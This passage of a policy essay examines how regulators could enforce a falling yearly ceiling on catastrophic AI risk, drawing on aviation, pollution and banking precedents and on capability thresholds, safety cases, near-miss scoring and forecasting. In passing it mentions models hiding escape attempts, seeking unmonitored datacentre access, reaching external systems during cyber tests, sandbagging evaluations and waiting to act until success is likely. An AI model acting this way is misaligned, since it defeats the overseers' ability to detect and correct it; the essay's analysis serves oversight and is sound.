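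The same logs could not verify compliance. By the rule of three, a year with no attempts shows only that the average is below three attempts a year. Three a year corresponds to an annual risk of 0.3%, 30 times the ceiling. So even if no evidence can verify that the risk is below the ceiling, some evidence may still reveal a breach.

A developer with ten recorded attempts could still dispute the figure of one in 1,000. If its safeguards stopped all but one attempt in 100,000, ten attempts a year would put the risk exactly at the ceiling. The regulator would therefore also need evidence about the safeguards. The logs would be worthless if an AI system could hide its attempts.

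Companies could supply some of this evidence now. The AI Futures Project wants them to share details of safety incidents, such as the recent hack of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models, and to disclose whether they have applied training pressure that makes their models appear safer than they are. It also suggests that they prepare for catching a model trying to get unmonitored access to the company's datacentre. An assessor who learned of several such attempts in one year would have good grounds for saying that a very low ceiling had been breached, even if she could not say by how much.

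As the ceiling falls, a breach can exceed it by a larger multiple without being detected. If precursor evidence can reveal an annual risk of 1% but nothing smaller, then in year 8 of the running example it reveals only breaches of at least 128 times the ceiling. By year 15, a breach must be more than 16,000 times the ceiling to be detected. The claim that no evidence can distinguish compliance from breach is false for large breaches early in the schedule, but it gets closer to true every year.

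Regulators in other fields have set limits that nobody could check directly, and their solutions differ.

### One in a billion for aircraft

US law requires that a catastrophic failure of an aircraft's systems, normally one that destroys the aircraft, be "extremely improbable". *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for manufacturers, translates this into an average probability on the order of one in a billion per flight-hour.

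The one-in-a-billion limit came from dividing up a larger risk budget. In the 1960s, British regulators certifying Concorde put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight-hours. They roughly estimated that a tenth of these came from the design of aircraft systems, and concluded that the probability of such accidents should be below one in 10 million per flight-hour. Analysing every hazard to check that total was onerous and somewhat impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share, one in a billion. If an aircraft had 300, all at the limit, the total would be three times what they intended.

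Manufacturers can calculate a probability for combinations of component failures, but the FAA doesn't accept the calculation alone. Component data are usually too imprecise for accurate estimates, so a result up to three times the limit can still count as "on the order of" one in a billion. When a manufacturer can't validate critical data, it should build extra conservatism into the analysis or the design. Even a result within the limit doesn't suffice if experience indicates that the failure can happen. The design also must not allow any single failure to be catastrophic, whatever its calculated probability.

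The FAA treats software differently. It accepts that exhaustive testing may be impossible for complex systems, and Butler and Finelli showed that testing could not confirm such low failure rates. Manufacturers may instead use what the agency calls development assurance, a planned process for finding and correcting errors in requirements, design and implementation. The process must be more rigorous when a malfunction would have worse effects. The FAA's *AC 20-115D*, a circular on software, refers to an industry standard that lists objectives for each stage of the work, activities for meeting them, and the evidence that shows a developer has met them. An inspector can check all of this without knowing how often the software will fail.

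The FAA leaves some risks out of its probability calculations. It considers quantifying crew errors infeasible, so analysts assume that pilots respond correctly if the warnings are recognisable and the workload isn't excessive. The definition of an external event also excludes sabotage. The FAA exempts some evacuation equipment, such as certain emergency lighting, from the probability requirement because nobody could determine how probable the many evacuation scenarios are. It asks for particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead.

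Aviation kept its very small number as a target for failures whose probability engineers can calculate, but stopped treating the number alone as proof of compliance. The manufacturer must still show that its design is acceptable before the aircraft carries passengers. Regulators avoid a permanent halt by accepting a disciplined development process as part of the evidence.

An AI regulator could borrow this arrangement but would have much less reason to trust it. The FAA has left the Concorde figures unchanged because experience in service shows that its combination of numbers, judgment and fail-safe design achieves acceptable safety. AI developers have no comparable record linking good process to a low risk of catastrophe. A ceiling on AI risk would also have to include deliberate misuse and human error, which the aviation number omits.

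### Discharge limits below what laboratories can measure

The closest match to an unverifiable ceiling comes from water pollution regulation. A US discharge permit may limit a pollutant to the concentration that protects the river or lake, which can be lower than any laboratory can reliably measure. The lowest concentration a method can reliably measure is called its quantification level.

The Great Lakes rules in the US Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR) require a permit to state a discharge limit "exactly as calculated", even when it is below the quantification level. The regulator names the most sensitive suitable method, and the discharger monitors for compliance down to the lowest level that method can quantify. If the limit is 1 microgram per litre and the quantification level is 10, a reading of 12 shows a breach, but the method can't establish that a true concentration of 6 is also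 above the limit.

Dischargers in this position must also run a programme to minimise the pollutant. At a minimum, they review and monitor its possible sources, test the wastewater entering their treatment system every quarter, carry out a cost-effective control strategy and report every year. The permit must include a clause that lets the regulator reopen the permit if new information shows that the discharge exceeds the limit. This information may be indirect, such as tests on fish or on a substitute substance.

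The practice extends beyond the Great Lakes. The American Petroleum Institute, an oil industry association, reviewed state regulations and found that states will set permit limits at or below detection or quantification levels where they think this necessary to protect water quality.

These regulators kept the limit needed to prevent harm but gave up punishing every breach of it. Even while it can't be measured, the limit sets the goal of the minimisation programme, and it becomes easier to enforce as laboratory measurements improve, without a new law. Failure to run the programme is also much easier to prove than a discharge of 6 micrograms.

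A regulator could treat AI the same way. The ceiling in year 8 would remain 1 in 12,800, but a developer would pass if an assessor could certify a risk of 1 in 1,000. This avoids a halt but loses the guarantee about total risk, since the certified risks would add up to 11.5% over a century instead of 2%.

The comparison is weaker for measurement. A chemist can establish a quantification level by testing samples that contain a known amount of the pollutant, but nobody can prepare an AI system with a known probability of causing a catastrophe. Assessors would disagree even about what the smallest verifiable risk is, and developers would lobby to have it set higher.

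Pollution can also accumulate until somebody finds it. Under the Great Lakes rules, if a pollutant's average concentration in fish from a body of water is above the relevant standard, every facility that discharges detectable amounts of it there must have a limit. A year of excessive AI risk in which nothing happens leaves no similar trace to measure. The harm from unpunished breaches also differs, because further pollution can often be stopped once it becomes visible, while an existential catastrophe can't be reversed.

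The pace of the decline is also a problem. The eCFR lets regulators give existing dischargers up to five years to meet a stricter limit, and the running example's ceiling falls 32-fold in that time.

### The bank models that regulators withdrew

In banking, regulators abandoned a probability standard for operational risk, which is the risk that a bank loses money through fraud, mistakes, system failures or outside events. The international rules known as Basel II let a bank use its own model to calculate the capital it needed for such losses, if the result met a 99.9% standard over one year. This meant that losses should exceed the calculated amount in no more than one year in 1,000.

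No bank could verify this standard from its own history, because by the rule of three it would need about 3,000 years without an excess loss to reach 95% confidence. Banks could pool their data, but they differ from one another, and a crisis can hit many of them at once.

The Basel Committee's *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (2016) proposed removing banks' models from the rules. The Committee, an international body of bank supervisors, had reviewed how banks used the models and found that their complexity and the wide range of modelling practices had made capital calculations more variable and eroded confidence in the resulting ratios. It did not cite the impossibility of testing a one-in-1,000 standard, but this probably made large differences between banks' results harder to resolve, because no record was long enough to show which model was right.

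The replacement contains no estimated probability. According to the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which hosts the Committee, the current formula takes a measure of the bank's business from its financial statements, then multiplies it by fixed coefficients and by a factor that depends on the bank's average past losses. Supervisors can check each step against the accounts. Countries have been adopting the formula over several years. South African banks effectively had to comply by July 2025, according to *Revised operational risk framework (Basel III)* (2025), from BLSA's tracker of business reforms.

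The simpler method also has drawbacks. Mignola, Ugoccioni and Cope (2016) tested the version proposed in March 2016 on hypothetical and realistic banks. They found that the required capital did not respond appropriately when a bank's risk changed, and did not distinguish between banks with different risks. Required capital also tended to vary more from bank to bank than it did under models fitted to loss data, although the Committee had criticized the models partly for their variability. These results apply to the proposal, not to the formula that the Committee adopted in 2017.

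Even the link to past losses was negotiable. *Revised SMA could allow banks to ignore past op risk losses*, a report in the trade publication Risk.net, describes a revision that would let national regulators drop the link. The report also cites an industry survey in which the first version could have raised the capital required for operational risk by 75%, so banks had a strong interest in the changes.

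Banking regulation thus kept the duty to hold capital but gave up a stated level of safety and much of its sensitivity to actual risk. This precedent is discouraging for AI in one respect, because experts with far more loss data than any AI assessor has could not produce tail estimates that regulators trusted. However, the banks were modelling their own risks and had an obvious interest in low results. Independent assessors who judged every AI company by the same methods might produce more comparable estimates.

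Capital also helps when the formula is wrong. A bank that holds $2 billion against operational losses can absorb a $1 billion loss even if no one estimated its probability correctly. No reserve can absorb human extinction, so an AI regulator who replaced the ceiling with a simple formula would depend entirely on how well the formula tracked the danger.

### Too imprecise, or worth attempting?

People disagree about whether imprecise estimates of AI risk are good enough to regulate with. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that represents leading AI developers, has doubts. Its *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) grants that risk thresholds have the most direct link to harm in society, but calls them "currently challenging to implement". The Forum argues that aviation regulators can draw on empirical data and well-understood failure modes, whereas AI has little history,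 may fail in unprecedented ways, and interacts with society in ways that are hard to model. It regards capability thresholds as an effective compromise for now, and expects risk thresholds to offer a more direct basis for decisions if robust estimation methods become available.

AI developers have an interest in avoiding numerical limits on harm, but an OECD account of a meeting on thresholds that the UK AI Security Institute helped to convene at the AI Action Summit describes the same difficulties. The account also records the objection that the nuclear industry was still new when people began to discuss thresholds for it. The Forum's contrast with aviation is too simple, since the FAA admits that its component data are imprecise and doesn't rely on a calculated failure rate for complex software.

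How much imprecision matters also depends on the ceiling. If an assessor estimates a risk of 0.1% a year and may be wrong by up to a factor of ten in either direction, she can still conclude that the risk is below a ceiling of 10%. She can say much less about a ceiling of 1 in 10,000. The Forum's objection therefore gets stronger as the ceiling falls.

The AI Futures Project disagrees and calls a maximum risk enforced through independent assessors its "best guess as to the ideal regulatory regime". A limit on computing power slows both safe and dangerous work. Under a risk limit, a company gains by using an algorithm that is ten times less efficient but safer, or by withdrawing a model it catches misbehaving. It may also advance quickly when it has a strong case that doing so is safe.

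The proposed regime would require companies to keep the weighted average of assessors' risk estimates below a limit, so a court would only have to compare two numbers, not verify the true risk. This answers the critic's argument that nobody could tell compliance from breach, because the law would define a breach by the estimate. But whether the rule limits the actual danger depends on the assessors, and the AI Futures Project lists this dependence among the plan's main weaknesses. The plan needs competent assessors and a government that gives their judgments real weight, and a poor version could displace rules that are harder to game.

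The group also mentions a version without government penalties, in which companies agree among themselves on a level of risk. If they all trusted the assessments, each could reduce its risk step by step as long as the others did the same. A company that suspected that a rival's assessment understated its risk would have a reason to leave the agreement, and one departure could restart the race.

### Proving that an assessor is biased

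Suppose an assessor believes that a company's annual risk is 1 in 1,000 but reports 1 in 10,000 because the company has promised her a job. The chance that ten years will pass without a catastrophe is 99% if her belief is right and 99.9% if her published figure is right, so the outcome will almost certainly be consistent with both.

Comparing an assessor's estimate with other assessors' doesn't establish whether she lowered it deliberately. If honest estimates typically differ from the average by a factor of ten (one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale), about one honest assessor in six will report a figure at least ten times below the average. Calibration tests won't expose a dishonest assessor either, because she can answer every practice question truthfully and lower only the estimate that is checked against the ceiling.

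Favouritism is easier to spot if it is selective. An assessor who estimates most companies' risk at three times the panel's average, but one company's at a third of it, should explain the difference. That company may really be safer, or she may have seen evidence that the other assessors missed. But if a government has picked assessors who favour the whole industry, their estimates won't show this pattern.

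The AI Futures Project compares enforcing a risk ceiling with enforcing a limit on computing power. A company could bribe officials to ignore computing that it uses for a forbidden purpose, but investigators could establish what the computers were doing. A risk assessment depends on someone's judgment, and "there's no way to prove their judgment was biased".

That is true of the judgment itself, but the conduct around it can leave evidence. Investigators can look for payments, job offers, suppressed test results, or an estimate that changed after a call from a minister, and a court can punish these without deciding what the risk was. Rules against such conduct would catch some corruption, but not an assessor who is sincerely too optimistic or who leans towards low numbers because she hopes to be reappointed. In the running example, an undetected tenfold understatement would keep a developer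 in compliance for about three extra years.

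## What a regulator could check instead of the risk itself

A regulator who can't prove that a risk assessor is biased might prefer a rule whose violations an inspector can see. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked 166 experts in autumn 2024 to rate, from −2 to 2, how far they agreed with 98 statements about limits on AI. They agreed most strongly, with an average of 1.56, that outsiders should be able to verify a limit.

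Instead of the annual risk itself, a regulator could check test scores, security standards, computing records, safety arguments, incident counts or statistical forecasts. Requirements based on these measures limit the danger only if meeting them also keeps the annual risk below the ceiling. Because the ceiling keeps falling, somebody has to show every year that this is still true.

### Capability thresholds derived from the ceiling

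Koessler and colleagues recommend relying mainly on capability thresholds while risk estimates stay unreliable, and they describe how to derive these thresholds. A company or regulator first sets a risk threshold. It then builds risk models, which trace how an AI model's abilities could lead to harm, and looks for the level of ability at which the estimated risk would exceed the risk threshold. Testers then only have to check whether an AI model has reached that level.

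A regulator first has to divide a ceiling on total risk among scenarios. For rocket launches, the US once limited the risk from debris, toxic releases and blast to 30 in a million each, then replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. An AI regulator would have to divide the total without knowing how many scenarios there are.

Suppose that in year 4 of the running example, when the ceiling is 0.125%, the regulator allots 0.05% to epidemics started by lone attackers with AI's help. Righetti estimates that effective AI coaching in laboratory work and planning would raise the annual risk of such an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.0%. A model that can give such coaching would therefore exceed the allotment unless safeguards removed 94% of the increase. The ability to coach becomes the capability threshold, and 94% becomes the standard for the safeguards. By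 year 8, the same share of the ceiling is 0.003%, so the safeguards have to remove 99.6% of the increase. The regulator can keep using the same capability test, but has to require much stricter safeguards for models that can coach.

The link between what a regulator can check and the risk itself is weakest in the risk model. If coaching raised the risk to 13%, the top of Righetti's 90% interval, the safeguards would already have to remove 99.6% of the increase in year 4. A tester could measure the AI model's ability perfectly and still not know which standard the safeguards have to meet.

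The choice of baseline can also make each company's reported risk a poor guide to the total. Koessler and colleagues usually prefer to count only the risk that AI adds to dangers that exist without it, but they find it unclear whether the baseline should include competitors' models. If it does, ten companies with similar models can each truthfully report that their own model adds almost nothing, even if the combined risk from all ten is far above the ceiling.

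Companies that already set capability thresholds seem to consider mainly whether an ability could cause large-scale harm and to neglect how likely that harm is. Koessler and colleagues say this can make the thresholds too strict when other factors would prevent the harm. They want risk estimates to inform the thresholds but not determine them, so a company could keep a threshold that its own estimate suggests is too loose if it has good reason to distrust the estimate. This is sensible while estimates are poor, but a threshold set this way no longer guarantees that total risk stays within the limit set by a declining schedule.

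*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo from a meeting of experts at Oxford, proposes sorting AI systems by the estimated probability and severity of harm wherever possible. If the error bars are too wide, it proposes judging how much of a described harmful scenario has come about, and using capability thresholds only where scenarios don't work either. It also proposes a safety buffer that grows with the measurement error. For example, a test score that can be wrong by five percentage points might need a five-point buffer. But this covers only the error in the test. The estimate linking the score to the annual risk may be wrong by a factor of ten, and a buffer for that would lower the threshold much further.

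Experts disagree about whether to require the link. In the survey by Schuett and colleagues, respondents outside the private sector tended to agree that companies should derive capability thresholds from risk thresholds (0.70 on average), while private-sector respondents were neutral (−0.08). Only about 25 respondents were from the private sector, and not all of them worked for AI developers. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) says OpenAI supports mandatory national safety regulation in the US and wants it to be "capability-based". If such a law set capability thresholds without stating the risk threshold behind them, nobody could show that they were too loose.

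### Pairing a danger signal with a safeguard

SaferAI's *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) pairs a *key risk indicator*, such as a model's score on a test, with a *key control indicator*, which measures how well the safeguards work. Once the maximum acceptable risk is fixed, each level of the risk indicator implies a minimum level of the control indicator. A developer that can't reach that minimum must pause development.

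Their fictional example uses Cybench, a set of cybersecurity problems for AI models. If a model solves 60% of the problems, the developer has to protect it against theft to "security level 3" to keep the risk of $500 million in damage below 1% a year.

They don't give the calculation behind this pairing, but we can supply plausible numbers. Suppose thieves who obtained a model at the 60% level would have a 20% chance of causing that much damage. To stay under the 1% limit, the chance of theft then has to be below 5% a year, and we can assume that security level 3 achieves this. If the limit halves every year, the permitted chance of theft falls to 2.5% in year 2 and to 1 in 2,560 in year 8. An auditor can check whether the company isolates the model and vets its staff. But by the rule of three, showing from experience with 95% confidence that the chance of theft is below 1 in 2,560 a year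 would take about 7,700 years without a theft.

The developer could instead leave security as it is and limit the model's abilities. With the chance of theft still at 5%, the thieves' chance of causing the damage would have to fall from 20% to 0.16% by year 8. Campos and colleagues expect this to be the usual case, because developers have few safeguards against the worst risks and can more easily vary their models' capabilities.

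Campos and colleagues suggest finding numbers like the 20% through a Delphi survey, in which experts answer in several rounds and see one another's responses. The experts might identify, for instance, the tasks an AI model would have to solve to raise a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large company by ten percentage points. Unlike most benchmarks, a test made of such tasks would be tied to a stated real-world risk. They concede that it is still hard to establish how tasks relate to risk. The estimates would also still rest on expert judgment.

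Developers could also train a model to do badly on the test, which would lower its score without making it less dangerous. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this, for example by training the model further on the relevant tasks and seeing whether its performance jumps.

Developers can no longer use low scores on tests of dangerous capabilities to show that a very capable model is safe, because the model can clearly cause harm. They would need evidence that the model won't cause it. Campos and colleagues propose, as one indicator, the percentage of a neural network's components that researchers can reverse-engineer accurately. An auditor could record that percentage, but nobody knows how much the annual risk falls when the percentage rises from 40% to 60%. As of early 2025, no method could give strong assurance for large language models.

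### Limits on how companies use computing power

A regulator can observe computing power more easily than risk. A company divides its chips among serving customers, making models more capable, and researching safety, and a regulator could control that division. Gan compares a risk ceiling with five rules for dividing the chips.

| Rule | What the regulator has to observe |
|---|---|
| Minimum shares for customers and safety research | How the company classifies its computing, and what safety research it publishes |
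| Pause, with all computing serving customers | That no computing trains or improves models |
| Pause, with the freed computing going to safety research | That capability research has stopped and the safety computing is used for safety |
| Only older models may assist AI research | Which model the researchers use |
| Minimum share for safety research, taken from customers | How the company classifies its computing, and what safety research it publishes |
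| Risk ceiling | The hazard, as outside assessors judge it |

The first five rules fix when models reach each level of capability (the fifth causes no delay), and the risk then depends on how productive safety research is. A ceiling fixes the hazard, and how long development takes depends on the research instead. In Gan's scenario, the ceiling delays development by 12 months if safety research is as productive as he assumes, 25 months if it is half as productive and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive.

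A regulator could enforce his most protective policy without measuring risk. The company spends all its computing on safety research for a year, then follows its original development path a year late. Because its computing power has quadrupled, capability research needs only an eighth of the total, down from half, and safety research gets the rest. If safety research is 69% as productive as assumed, the lowest level at which this policy keeps the hazard under his ceiling, the probability of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. Customers get nothing for 30 months. The 8% is not a prediction, because most of the inputs are judgments. It is still four times the running example's total, and it covers only the two and a half years of rapid development.

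An inspector could use computing records to confirm every step of this policy even if the policy did nothing to reduce risk. If safety research produced no protection, minimum shares would raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, and a rule allowing only older models in research would raise it by 16.8, because both rules would only keep dangerous models in use for longer. Gan also tried ten sets of assumptions about safety research. Minimum shares lowered the risk in all ten, by 15 to 71 points, while the effect of a ceiling ranged from a 24-point increase to a 74-point decrease.

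Safety research is also hard to tell apart from capability research. The AI Futures Project proposes making companies publish the results and most of the code from the computing they set aside for safety. A company that used this computing to improve its models would then be funding research that its competitors could copy. The required share would start at about 5% of a company's computing, low enough that misuse would do little harm, and rise to perhaps 25%. But companies may keep their best code out of any research they have to publish, which would make the research less relevant to their most advanced models.

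The effect of a delay also depends on when it happens. The AI Futures Project objects that fixed shares gain most of their extra time while models are still fairly weak, when time is less valuable than it is later. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds a foreign rival that keeps racing. In that case, a monthly ceiling lowers the leading country's risk but raises the world's, because it slows the leader just when systems are very capable and the rival can catch up. The risk ceiling in a declining schedule covers all developers, so a domestic rule could push total risk further above that ceiling even if every domestic developer passed inspection.

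### Safety cases and embedded evaluators

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to safety-critical industries. Reviewers can check whether the evidence exists, whether it supports the conclusions and whether the developer keeps the promises the argument depends on.

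The AI Futures Project wants companies to have plans for events such as a training run that produces a more capable model than expected, and internal rules that ensure staff follow those plans. An outside evaluator with an employee's access could see whether the company ignored a warning sign last month. She would learn much less from a finished safety case, because whoever writes it decides what to include.

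How much review helps depends on how many flaws the reviewers would find. Take a safety case with a 10% chance of being flawed, where the annual risk is 1% if it is flawed and zero if it isn't. The overall risk is 0.1%, which meets the running example's ceilings until year 4. Now let a team of evaluators review the case, and assume that they would find 80% of flaws and raise no false alarms. If they find nothing, the chance of a flaw falls to

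0.1 × 0.2 / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 2.2%

and the overall risk to 0.022%, which meets the ceilings until year 6. If a second, independent team also finds nothing, the chance of a flaw falls to 0.44%, and the case holds until year 8. So each good independent review keeps up with the schedule for about two more years. But if the flaws the first team missed are ones that nobody in the field would notice, the second review adds nothing.

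Aircraft become dangerous when they fly, but Campos and colleagues point out that an AI system might escape control during training, so a safety case that arrives just before release could come too late. A regulator could require a new safety case before a large training run starts and another before the run continues past set points.

Companies have sometimes paused training voluntarily. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, while it strengthened its safeguards. The company restarted the run later that month. Under a safety-case rule, it could have restarted only after outsiders accepted its safety argument.

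In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded outside evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. How much these promises help a regulator depends on their terms. An evaluator who can see everything but needs the company's permission to publish is of little use, and one whose contract the company can decline to renew has a reason to go easy on it. Campos and colleagues ask developers to commit not to interfere with or suppress outsiders' findings. A law could go further and have the regulator choose and pay the evaluators.

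### Counting near misses

The previous section's example of escape attempts gave every attempt the same chance of success. Nuclear regulators do better by scoring each event.

Under its accident sequence precursor programme, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission takes an actual event at a reactor, such as the failure of a backup pump, and calculates how likely core damage was given what had already gone wrong. It counts an event as a precursor if that probability was at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it was at least one in 1,000.

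An AI regulator could add up the scores of a year's incidents to estimate the annual risk from catastrophes that begin in the same ways. Say there are ten incidents. Evaluators give eight of them a 1 in 100,000 chance of having led to catastrophe, one a chance of 1 in 10,000 and one a chance of 1 in 1,000. The total is

8 × 0.00001 + 0.0001 + 0.001 ≈ 0.0012

or 0.12%, which is just within the running example's ceiling for year 4 and almost twice the ceiling for year 5. Most of the total comes from the worst incident. If the evaluators had given it a chance of 1 in 100, the total would be 1.0%.

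The nuclear commission can calculate such scores because it has a risk model of each plant and knows which systems could still have prevented core damage after the pump failed. Nobody has a comparable model of what else would have to happen for an AI system that breaks out of a test environment to cause serious harm. A hundred incidents are enough to estimate their underlying rate to within about 20%, but the scores for those incidents may be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

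The 2026 incidents could help with the early steps. According to eWeek, the pause at OpenAI followed an incident in which an unreleased model reached external systems during internal cyber testing. Evaluators could establish which safeguards failed and which held, how soon somebody noticed, and how often similar models get that far in the same tests. They could also replay the incident in a simulation with one more safeguard switched off. But they shouldn't treat the rate as typical of ordinary use, because the incident happened during a test of the model's hacking skills. They could also learn little from it about whether a system that reached the internet would go on to do something irreversible.

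Near-miss data are likely to be most informative where small harms come before large ones. Caputo and colleagues expect this pattern in cybersecurity, since AI will probably defeat weakly defended systems before well-defended ones and victims already report many attacks. There might be fewer warnings before a loss of control, especially if a capable system waited to act until it was likely to succeed. Judging compliance by the number of near misses would give companies a reason to monitor less, because better monitoring finds more incidents. A regulator would therefore have to punish concealment much more heavily than the incidents themselves.

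### Forecasting rare behaviour from tests

A developer may test a model on thousands of prompts before releasing it to people who will send billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones and colleagues (2025) estimate what harmful behaviour those billions of prompts will produce. They measure each test prompt's *elicitation probability*, the chance that it would produce the harmful behaviour, rather than only recording whether it did so in the test. This chance can be measured even when it is tiny, because a language model assigns a probability to every possible output.

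The method then extrapolates from the worst prompts. In an invented example, one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a billion, and one in 10,000 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million. Prompts with a thousand times the elicitation probability are therefore a hundred times rarer. If this pattern continues, the worst of 10 million prompts will produce the harmful behaviour about 3% of the time. A tester who sent 10,000 prompts once each would almost certainly not have seen that behaviour.

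Jones and colleagues found that such forecasts worked for up to a thousand times as many prompts as they had tested. The behaviours they forecast included helping with dangerous chemistry and taking power-seeking actions. This improves on the rule of three, which uses only one fact about the test results, that there were no failures.

For a model used a billion times a year, verifying an annual ceiling of 1 in 10,000 by the rule of three takes 30 trillion tests. With a thousandfold extrapolation, about 10 billion test prompts would be enough to forecast the model's behaviour over the 10 trillion uses in which that ceiling allows one catastrophe. However, the forecast carries no guarantee. It assumes that the pattern continues beyond the tested range and that the test prompts resemble real ones, although attackers will try to use prompts that don't. Someone also has to specify the harmful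 behaviour in advance and estimate how often it would lead to catastrophe.

So the method could replace one weak step in a risk estimate, guessing how often a model will misbehave, with a measurement. It is less suited to a loss of control that develops over weeks of work by many AI agents, because no single prompt and response would contain the danger.

### Three ways to amend the schedule

None of these substitutes can show that the annual risk is below one in a million, so a legislature that wants a declining schedule has to decide what happens when the ceiling becomes too small to verify. The table applies three possible amendments to the running example, assuming the smallest verifiable risk is 1 in 1,000. Each total is the sum of the permitted yearly risks.

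| Amendment | What the regulator enforces | Total permitted risk |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the ceiling at the smallest verifiable risk | A ceiling of 1 in 1,000 from year 5 | Unlimited, unless the evidence keeps improving fast enough |
| Keep the ceiling falling as a design target | The substitutes | 2% if the links to risk hold |
| Require each year's risk to be half the previous year's | The yearly reduction | Twice the first year's risk, whatever that was |

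If the ceiling stays fixed, the total risk grows without limit, but better evidence can make the total finite again. Suppose the smallest risk that assessors can verify halves every ten years, and the ceiling falls with it. The risk from year 5 onwards then adds up to 2%, which brings the total to 3.9%. If the halving takes five years, the total is 2.9%, and if it takes twenty, 5.9%. The extra risk is modest, but only if the improvement never stops.

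The amendment also gives developers a reason to keep the evidence poor, because they are allowed to run a risk of 1 in 1,000 as long as nobody can verify a lower risk. The legislature could counter this by setting dates on which the ceiling falls whether or not the evidence has improved, though that brings back the possibility of a halt.

Under the second amendment, the ceiling keeps falling on paper, much as aircraft designers work to a failure rate that no test can confirm. Developers comply by meeting capability thresholds, paired indicators and safety-case requirements, which regulators derive anew each year from the lower ceiling. The promised total remains 2%, but only for someone who trusts the links. A person who gives them a 90% chance of holding, and expects a 20% eventual risk if they don't, should put the total at

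0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%

With a 99% chance of holding, the total would be 2.2%. Regulators can use the falling target to work out how much stricter next year's substitutes have to be, which they couldn't do with a constant ceiling. But a developer that passes every check has complied with the law even if its actual risk is a hundred times the target.

The third amendment avoids absolute numbers. A reduction in risk is easier to estimate than its level, because an error made in both years cancels out when they are compared. For example, an assessor might be wrong by a factor of ten about how many people would try to make a virus, but if she is wrong by the same factor in both years, her estimate of the reduction is unaffected. But the total risk still depends on a first-year figure that nobody has verified. If the risk halves each year, a first-year risk of 1% gives a total of 2%, while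 5% gives a total of 10%. Small errors in the yearly reduction also add up. Starting from 1%, a true reduction of 40% a year gives a total of 2.5%, and one of 10% a year gives a total of 10%.

Halving the risk every year may also be difficult. In Gan's scenario, a year of safety research at the usual share of computing cuts a given model's hazard to 36% of what it was. To halve the overall hazard, the company could let more capable models raise the unprotected hazard by only about 40% that year. At full speed, they raise it roughly 1,200-fold in 18 months.

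Koessler and colleagues describe a softer requirement in British safety law, that a risk be "as low as reasonably practicable". The operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. An inspector doesn't need to know the risk to check whether a company has adopted every affordable safeguard. However, the law sets no minimum yearly reduction, so if affordable safeguards run out, it permits yearly risks that add up without limit.

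Assessors would eventually run short of evidence to check a strict halving rule, too. If they checked it by counting incidents, and there were 100 comparable incidents in year 1, a compliant industry would have about six in year 5 and fewer than one in year 8. From then on, a year without an incident could not show whether the risk had halved again or stayed the same.
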